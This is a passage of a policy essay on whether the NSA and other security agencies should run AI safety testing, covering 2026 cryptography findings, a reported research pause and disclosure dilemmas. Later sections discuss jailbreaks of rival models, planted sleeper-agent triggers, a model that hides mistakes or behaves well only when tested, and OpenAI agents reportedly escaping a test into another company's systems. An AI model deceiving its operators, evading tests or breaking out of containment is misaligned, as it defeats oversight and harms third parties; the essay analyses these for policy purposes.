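In the autumn Trump gave the intelligence agencies' top official a leading role in AI policy as well. On 29 September the White House announced a new executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had still not said how it would check that they kept their promises.

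Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that the executive branch must now say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This requirement explains the new names of CAISI and the NSA's security centre.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

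The force is broader than an intelligence body. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But Clayton oversees the agencies that most want to use these models for spying. By early November Trump had formally established the force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. It is unclear whether the force will have any say over the NSA's tests or CAISI's unpublished findings.

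## The encryption weaknesses AI companies found in 2026

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government privately. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch quickly to post-quantum encryption, but no official has said publicly which methods are weak. Journalists have since reported that the NSA asked AI companies to pause such research and may require them to show the agency future findings first.

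### From private reports to a public warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, gives the fullest account of the private talks. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the AI-testing centre within NIST, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks had been going on since the summer. VandeHei did not name his sources.

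Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed part of this account on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, promptly reported them, and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. But they are withholding the exact dates. If the first reports reached the NSA between June and September, the agency knew about the weaknesses for roughly two to six months before it warned the public.

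Rumours had spread in the meantime. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks much of the early talk reflected a misreading of a prediction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had said that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major results, and that some would break encryption already in use.

On 2 December, the NSA warned of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) struck a calmer tone in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, saying the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

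The two messages had different audiences. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Most people do not need to keep their shopping history secret for that long.

Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also told organisations with sensitive data to hurry but advised "a measured approach" for most users, according to Otto. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026).

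The lack of detail caused confusion. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. He later softened his message to "follow the NSA guidelines" (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and its price fell sharply anyway.

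NIST said nothing until late on 3 December, when it told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods and said that experts should urgently reconsider how long older methods would remain adequate (NIST, 2026). It promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. But Soghoian points out that NIST named no algorithms and did not link to the statement from its home page.

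Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

### Research that Anthropic had already published

Some news reports confused the secret findings with other cryptography research that Anthropic had published. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

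On 30 November the company published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Otto's article of 2 December presented the NSA's warning as a response to them, but three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Bellovin joked that the lattice result mattered little in practice without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

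NIST said it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it did not make clear whether that research included the secret findings. Soghoian thinks NIST meant the lattice papers, in which case it has said nothing specific about the secret findings.

### Why experts suspect 256-bit elliptic curves

The main clue is a list of examples in the NSA's advisory. The agency told operators to check for encryption methods on neither its current nor its previous approved list. The examples included all elliptic curves for key agreement or signatures except P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones.

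Valsorda noticed that most of the examples still in common use rely on numbers of about 256 bits. These examples include P-256, a NIST standard, and Ed25519, a signature method closely related to X25519. The agency also listed pairing-based cryptography, a more specialised family that mostly uses curves of about the same strength.

The NSA treated RSA differently, accepting 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap and even 2,048-bit keys for some old systems. By standard estimates, the best publicly known attacks need about 2¹¹² steps to break 2,048-bit RSA and about 2¹²⁸ to break a 256-bit curve. If the NSA had only wanted stronger encryption, it should have been more worried about 2,048-bit RSA than about 256-bit curves. Its advice makes more sense if it has learned of a problem that affects 256-bit curves but not RSA.

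Valsorda also inferred that the attack works on ordinary computers, because the NSA attributed the news to AI companies and mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

However, the security developer Matthew Garrett argues in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind. The absence of Ed25519 from the list therefore does not by itself mean that the agency considers it insecure.

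In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) read the list much as Valsorda did. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 "was broken". Cryptographers use that word for any method that turns out weaker than expected, even if attacking it is still impractical, as it would be if a new attack reduced the work of breaking P-256 from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰.

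A weakness in 256-bit curves is probably the best explanation of the NSA's advice, but this is still an inference. Schneier did not name his source and did not know the details. In their December statements, neither the government nor the companies identified the weak methods.

### Whether the NSA asked for a pause

On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work that might lead to breakthroughs in code-breaking. On 3 December, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped such work at the NSA's request. On 6 December, two unnamed people told Reuters that Google had stopped too, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

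| Company | When the pause reportedly began | Response to Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October, according to one source | None |
| Google | November | None |
| OpenAI | By late November | Pointed to the joint statement of 5 December |

VandeHei agrees that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to crack encryption. Anthropic released its lattice papers on 30 November, so any pause there did not stop all publication of cryptography research.

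In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argued against a pause without mentioning one. They cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written in Fortune the day before that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She wanted researchers to disclose their findings carefully and keep working, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few companies.

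OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more willing to defer to the government. In a podcast released on 6 December, he said officials were right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

In its latest response, on 8 December, the NSA told Lotz (2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*) that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies targeting their models, research and staff.

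*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) presented this as a rebuttal of the reports about a pause. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA could have made such a request and still believe it was not slowing technology in general. A request is likely, given how many outlets have reported one, but the NSA has neither confirmed nor clearly denied it.

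One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If that gap also applies to cryptography, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

### The proposed rules and unreleased models

According to the Reuters story in Geo News, the NSA has sent AI companies a set of possible rules for future research. People doing sensitive cryptography work would need US security clearances, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA is also considering requiring that it get a "first look" at any significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

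Governments often require clearances for people who work on secret projects, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The headline of Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, repeats Soghoian's objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Large companies and independent experts told Geller that controls on research would damage national security (*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, 2026).

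A "first look" would resemble China's two-day reporting rule for software flaws. But early knowledge of a weak encryption method would stay useful for much longer, because replacing the method across the internet takes years, while the maker of a flawed product can usually patch it within weeks.

The NSA's influence apparently extends beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally slows them. He also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". This seems to conflict with Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licences for new models. But VandeHei did not name the models or say why they were held back. The NSA's statement that it is not slowing technology may have been partly a reply to his story.

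He nevertheless called the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking". In his view, no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the most advanced models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

### Two readings of the NSA's conduct

On the favourable reading, the NSA learned of a weakness that would take years to remove, told people what to replace it with, and withheld the details an attacker would need. It issued the warning sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. It gave enough information for outside experts to work out within hours what they should probably replace first. Valsorda praised the agency for accepting a widely available hybrid it had previously discouraged, because this would let people move faster.

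On the unfavourable reading, the NSA learned months early of a weakness that few others could exploit. Valsorda suggests the government may have chosen the words "immediate and widespread" because an attack is barely practical and only a few organisations could afford it. The NSA is presumably one of them. The weakness would then closely resemble Michael Hayden's example of "nobody but us".

The NSA also gives up less by warning people about weak encryption than by reporting a software flaw. A patch makes an exploit useless, but new encryption protects only future messages, so the agency could still try to decrypt traffic it had already recorded.

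The public's data may have been in more danger than the government's own secrets. The NSA's previous list of approved methods already required P-384 or stronger for elliptic-curve key agreement. If the problem is limited to 256-bit curves, classified systems that followed those rules were better protected than many websites and phones. The NSA warned the public, although the critics' incentive argument predicts that an agency will be less careful in this situation.

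That warning would be stronger evidence of public spirit if the NSA had found the weakness itself. At least two companies already knew about weaknesses of this kind, and others with similar models would probably find them soon. This makes p in the retention rule high, so even an agency that gives little weight to the public's losses might have warned people, as with the Exchange flaws.

Both readings could be partly true, since an agency can warn the public and also exploit what it has learned. The favourable reading fits the NSA's known actions better, because no public evidence shows that it has used the findings to read anyone's messages. The "first look" proposal is harder to defend. Limiting who sees a dangerous finding may protect the public, but showing it to the NSA before NIST protects the public only if the NSA must promptly pass it on to people who can fix the problem.

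### Facts that would tell the readings apart

Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies reported them. The agency claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and it knew of an important attack on ciphers long before outsiders published it in 1990. If it had known for years that the curves were weak, it would have kept the flaw secret while banks and phone makers built products that relied on those curves.

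The NSA's past advice does not show whether it already knew of the weaknesses. In 2005 it urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves, which would have been odd if it knew of a serious problem with the curves. In 2015 it told those who had not yet switched to avoid spending much on the change and to prepare for quantum-resistant methods instead. That fits the agency's stated worry about quantum computers, but would also fit a private discovery about the curves. VandeHei's report that the companies' progress "spooked" the NSA doesn't help much either, because the agency would be alarmed whether the weaknesses were new to it or a secret that others were about to discover. An inspector with full access could establish when the NSA first knew, and publish the date without revealing how any attack works.

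How long officials take to disclose everything would be further evidence. They have a good reason to withhold a working method while most of the internet remains vulnerable, but much less reason to withhold the names of the weak algorithms. Experts have already guessed the names with confidence, and organisations need them to decide what to replace first. Soghoian fears that without the names, a panicked rush of upgrades could knock important systems offline. If the names were still secret after the major companies had replaced their own encryption in 2027, the unfavourable reading would become more plausible.

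It also matters who sees the findings first. VandeHei reports that the companies told CAISI, which is part of NIST, as well as the NSA, so part of NIST may have known from the start. The public doesn't know whether or when NIST's cryptographers saw the same material. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process may not have given other departments a say, because its public rules cover flaws the government discovers, and companies discovered these.

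It is unclear whether NIST's experts are free to speak. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and to have NIST, not the NSA, speak for it on encryption. There is no public evidence that the NSA silenced NIST, whose staff may just have needed more time. The timetable NIST has promised will be an early test of whether its experts can speak freely, because its cryptographers will have to set dates for retiring RSA and the elliptic curves, and could explain why any of those dates differ.

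## Does the lesson from cryptography apply to AI safety?

The argument against putting AI safety work in agencies such as the NSA relies largely on an analogy with encryption and software flaws. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When an agency's two missions conflict over something valuable, the agency tends to favour attack.
2. Secrecy prevents outsiders from noticing and correcting this.
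3. Findings about how AI models fail are often useful for attack.
4. Safety work inside such an agency will therefore suffer, because the agency will keep secret some findings that it ought to report.

### Testing the premises

The NSA has more reason to want AI models fixed than it had with most software, because the government depends so heavily on these models. Vinh Nguyen, the agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* with Horowitz. The paper explains this dependence, calling AI a technology that the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

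But the government depended on Windows too, and the NSA still kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for more than five years. AI may also make it easier for an agency to protect only itself. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security, allows agencies to customise commercial models or build their own. The NSA could therefore add a filter to its own copy of a model and leave the public version unchanged, and its AI security centre is not responsible for protecting a hospital's chatbot.

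A different objection to the premise about secrecy is that outsiders know far more about AI than they knew about codes in the 1970s. IBM and the NSA knew of one attack on ciphers about 16 years before anyone published it. AI companies know their own models best, but Leicht, in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, thinks independent evaluators have the most expertise outside those companies. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Nguyen describes the national security community as "still building fluency in frontier AI". If the NSA kept quiet about a flaw in a popular model, someone else would probably find it before long.

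Outsiders who find the flaw still cannot see what the agency decided to do about it. The June order has the NSA's director classify models using secret tests. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that a company cannot "see or contest" the benchmark, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, annotated the order and called the secrecy "unusual". He wrote that evaluators often hide their test questions but routinely publish their methods and results.

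Leicht warns that such secrecy reinforces itself, because once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. Trade secrets make the problem worse. Two Microsoft cryptographers could find the possible backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the algorithm, but nobody can study a closed AI model that way without its developer's permission.

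Only some safety findings help attackers. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, distinguishes AI systems that misbehave without any attacker from those that an attacker tricks. A new way to trick a model is useful to a spy, but an agency would gain little by hiding a better way to train models to admit their mistakes, because it is of little use in an attack.

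Even when a finding resembles a software flaw, a developer can usually make an attack harder but cannot remove the weakness as cleanly as a patch would remove a software flaw. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and a related CSET summary note that weaknesses in machine learning are often hard to pin down but easy to exploit.

If a fix would be incomplete, keeping an attack on a model secret is more tempting for an agency, but it is also easier to defend and can be the right decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack is worth 10 to the agency and the expected loss to the public from secrecy is 20. If disclosure led to a complete fix, it would prevent the whole loss, and an agency that gave the public's losses full weight would disclose. If the fix stopped only 40 percent of the damage, disclosure would prevent a loss of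 8, and the same agency would keep the attack secret.

### A way past a rival model's safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The NSA might find one that works on several American models and also on a Chinese model that a ministry in Beijing uses to sort its documents. The agency could perhaps use it to get the ministry's model to reveal the contents of those documents. If the NSA told the American companies, they would strengthen their safeguards, and the Chinese developer might well learn of the problem and do the same. Keeping the jailbreak secret would be very close to retaining a zero-day, because the agency would benefit while everyone who uses the American models remained exposed.

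CSET asked whether governments that know about such weaknesses are "obligated to disclose them". The United States has no clear public answer. The published rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process date from 2017, before chatbots were widely used, and it is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw under them.

The public record so far is better than this scenario suggests. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to Claude, and that they found several ways around its protections, including a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request. But these researchers were working with Anthropic, so they could not easily have hidden the results from it. When somebody jailbroke Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, officials forced it off the market instead of quietly exploiting the weakness.

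That episode also showed that the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic called the problem narrow, while officials stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that the NSA and CAISI, the civilian testing centre, jointly collect reports of jailbreaks. The two bodies would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and authorise any public disclosure. The rating would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it works in long tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it.

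Such a body would be useful because publishing a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed is dangerous, and developers often provide no clear way to report one privately, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. But testing each jailbreak on other models would also show the NSA which ones work on Chinese systems, and the agency would then help decide whether to disclose them. The plan would be safer if CAISI alone made that decision and the NSA could not use the reports for spying.

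### A hidden behaviour in a model used abroad

An AI sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers different behavior. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono gives the examples of a model that suddenly refuses requests, targets allies or manipulates stock prices. An agency that secretly planted such a trigger in a foreign army's model would have something like the secret number behind Dual_EC_DRBG.

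No public evidence shows that any agency has planted hidden triggers in an AI model. If one did, it would be tempted to keep secret both the tampering and its best methods for detecting triggers, because a general detection method would expose its own triggers along with everyone else's. For the same reason, it might discourage others from developing such methods.

However, a planted trigger would be a poorer "nobody but us" weakness than Dual_EC_DRBG. An outsider has no realistic chance of guessing that generator's secret number, but Miyazono points out that a trigger can go off by accident. People also copy and adapt models, so a trigger meant for a foreign army could end up in an American product.

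The US government fears sleeper agents in its own systems, so it has good reason to pay for detection. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or secretly alter the AI that American forces depend on. But an agency could meet that requirement with a secret detector that it used only on government systems, leaving banks and hospitals without one. Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot that would include testing how well leading AI companies guard against tampering during training. The best organisation to run it would be one with no triggers of its own to protect.

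### A model that deceives its operators

Suppose an NSA tester finds that a model hides its mistakes, or behaves well only when it detects a test. The agency can hardly use this flaw against a foreign power, and its own analysts may rely on the same model. It cannot easily retrain the model, so it needs the developer's help. In this case the agency gains from telling the developer, as it did when flaws threatened encryption that it used itself.

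Government policy also gives agencies a reason to want to know when a model is deceiving them. NSPM-11 tells agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

But the June order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could warn a company without telling its competitors or the public. If the deception came from a training method that several companies use, the others would need the evidence too. The developer might also prefer to keep the problem quiet, since news that its model lies would put off customers. Then neither the agency nor the developer would have much reason to publish it.

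A deceptive Chinese model creates a sharper conflict between offensive priorities and public safety. If the Chinese army relies on the model, American officials may be glad to let it fail. That would be reasonable if the failure affected only a logistics office, but reckless if the model controlled weapons or could attack computers outside China, because other countries could then be harmed too.

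Civilian investigators have already handled a related case in public. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, took on the evaluation of what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people would have felt much worse about an "underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency" doing it. But outside investigators may not see everything either. The New York Times headlined a story about the aftermath "After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash", according to the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage.

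### An unsafe model that the agency relies on

An agency that relies on a model for its daily work may not want to hear that the model is unsafe. Its officials would have to suspend operations and admit that they chose badly, and they might fall behind a rival while they looked for a replacement. They therefore benefit from keeping the finding quiet, even though they can't use it for attack. The risk falls on the agency's own staff, soldiers who depend on its work and members of the public who use the same model.

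Dual_EC_DRBG is a partial precedent, since the cost of replacing it apparently helped persuade the NSA to keep supporting it. Replacing an AI model may be harder. Ferren and Nguyen note that even after designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon kept using Claude while it struggled to find an alternative.

Official policy adds to this pressure. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, instructed its agencies in a strategy memorandum to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. The department, which includes the NSA, wants to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a "Barrier Removal Board" in the memorandum that can waive any requirement not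 set by law.

The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" slow progress. Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that "we are blowing up these barriers" (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). In Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, a critic complains that the department now measures success by how quickly it adopts AI, not by how reliably the AI works. Although some testing rules may well be slow and pointless, an official who finds a serious fault in a popular model will have to report it to superiors who are judged on speed.

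NSPM-11 also requires contracts or other safeguards that prevent any company from disabling or degrading an AI system that American forces depend on. No army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its equipment in a war. But the rule also means that a developer who discovered a dangerous fault could not withdraw the model from military use unless the agency that relied on it agreed.

Nguyen is more optimistic and reads NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards. Agencies, Nguyen writes, must test a system before they deploy it, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also sees more continuity than change in the memorandum, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. As noted in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but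 drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

Commanders have a strong interest in tools that work, because their own people may die if the tools fail. They should therefore find obvious faults quickly. They are less likely to find a fault that appears once in ten thousand uses, or one that mostly harms foreign civilians.

### Dangers that a security agency may overlook

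Encryption always has an opponent because its purpose is to keep somebody out, whereas AI can cause harm without one. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that "safety" usually means preventing harm in general, while "security" implies protection against an adversary. It warns of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" in Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar shift in American policy, from making AI follow human values to protecting it from threats such as cyberattacks.

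The June order, for example, focuses on hacking. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, called this focus understandable but wanted the government to consider other dangerous abilities too. Uren notes in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that biological and chemical weapons are "not exactly the expertise that NSA holds".

A broader list of weapons would still leave out harms that involve no weapon. According to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, the order contains no binding protections for privacy or civil rights, or against discrimination, and does not require companies to report failures outside cyber security. If a model wrongly flagged thousands of people for benefit fraud, the NSA would have no motive to hide the error, but it would also have no reason to look for it.

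Surveillance is different because the NSA does have an interest there. A model that can search millions of conversations for signs of dissent threatens civil liberties, but it is also valuable to an agency that intercepts communications. In June, EFF analyst Matthew Guariglia warned Congress that generative AI would "supercharge" unconstitutional mass surveillance (EFF, 2026). NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance but gives citizens no right they could enforce in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

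These gaps would matter less if civilian bodies covered them and published their findings, but CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations. This loss is greater than it would be in cryptography, where any mathematician can download a standard and attack it. The public can test a closed model only through the access its developer allows, so it relies much more on the few evaluators who have greater access.

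A move to a security agency could also weaken testing for ordinary harms by drawing away staff and money, even if nobody intended it. However, the evidence so far doesn't show that the NSA caused the narrowing. Britain renamed its institute but kept it in a civilian department, and the White House wrote the June order.

### A critique from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf worked at OpenAI until 2021 and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. Khlaaf's criticism of military AI is based on engineering rather than the history of spying. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means using established safety terms for much weaker methods.

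In fields such as nuclear power, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. At the strictest level of one common four-level scale, a safety system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. An AI company might instead promise that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely one has to be.

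Khlaaf and West take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts should measure risks but elected governments should decide which ones to accept. He also observed that military organisations tend to put the welfare of the state ahead of the risk to individuals. His observation resembles the critics' charge that the NSA gives too little weight to the public's losses.

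On this view, moving AI tests from the NSA to a civilian body would not be enough. Khlaaf and West also criticise Britain's institute because it tests what models can do in general instead of whether they are safe for a particular job. They are right that the two differ. A commander who learns from a test that a model can find flaws in software still does not know how often it will mistake an ambulance for a tank.

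Khlaaf and West's remedy would give defence bodies a large role. They want the armed forces to apply their own strict testing standards to AI instead of making an exception for it. At least one senior official has openly warned about commercial models. Khlaaf and West quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said that such models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

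Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they dismiss the dangers of highly capable models as speculative. Since they wrote, Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of serious software flaws, and OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test. Khlaaf considers talk of rogue machines a distraction in the OpenAI case, and blames companies that ignore safety practices from other industries. Poor containment probably let the agents out, but their escape mattered because they were able to break into another company's systems.

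The AI Now Institute is open to some government work on security. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the risks of military AI. But Khlaaf worried that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear these systems for use before they were ready.

### What the security agencies can offer

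Defenders of the agencies reply that civilian AI safety efforts have too little knowledge, money and authority. Nguyen thinks AI companies "see existential risk in every corner" but lack the experience to judge which threats are real, while security officials lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones. Joint testing would let each group correct the other's mistakes.

The difference in resources is large. Miyazono's proposed pilot on sleeper agents would cost as much as 25 years of CAISI's budget. NSPM-11, by contrast, calls for new high-security computing centres and a place to test AI for national security work, if Congress provides the money. It also orders the NSA's director and other officials to submit standard methods for testing AI, which they may publish where appropriate. Companies and civilian testers could then use any published methods too.

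Companies also respond to security agencies' requests. Under the voluntary system, a few companies decide whether the government can examine models that could work as cyberweapons, which Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS calls "untenable, to put it mildly". This is a strong argument for giving the government legal authority to examine them, but that authority need not belong to an intelligence agency. The Brennan Center points out that Congress could create and fund an independent body to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

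The agencies' best contribution may be protecting AI companies from theft. NSPM-11 directs them to offer companies threat intelligence, joint exercises, and help vetting staff and securing data centres. The NSA gains nothing if Chinese spies steal an American model, so its interests on this mostly match the public's, and the analogy with cryptography gives little reason to object to the work.

Early access for defenders is harder to separate from offensive use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America’s Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* proposes giving vetted teams quick access to powerful models so they can find and patch flaws. But its list of possible recipients includes the NSA and US Cyber Command, which also break into foreign networks. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, officials told Bloomberg that the NSA had tested Mythos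 on Microsoft's products, but they did not say what the NSA found or whether it already knew about the flaws.

Uren wants intelligence agencies to help assess models but not control the process. Leicht accepts that governments will tighten their control over AI, partly for good reasons, but wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators to share the power. If independent evaluators became better at testing than the NSA, the agency could no longer argue that only it could do the job. Leicht therefore supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that provides for such evaluators. The evaluators would still need access to the models and the authority to publish their findings, even when an intelligence agency would rather keep them secret.
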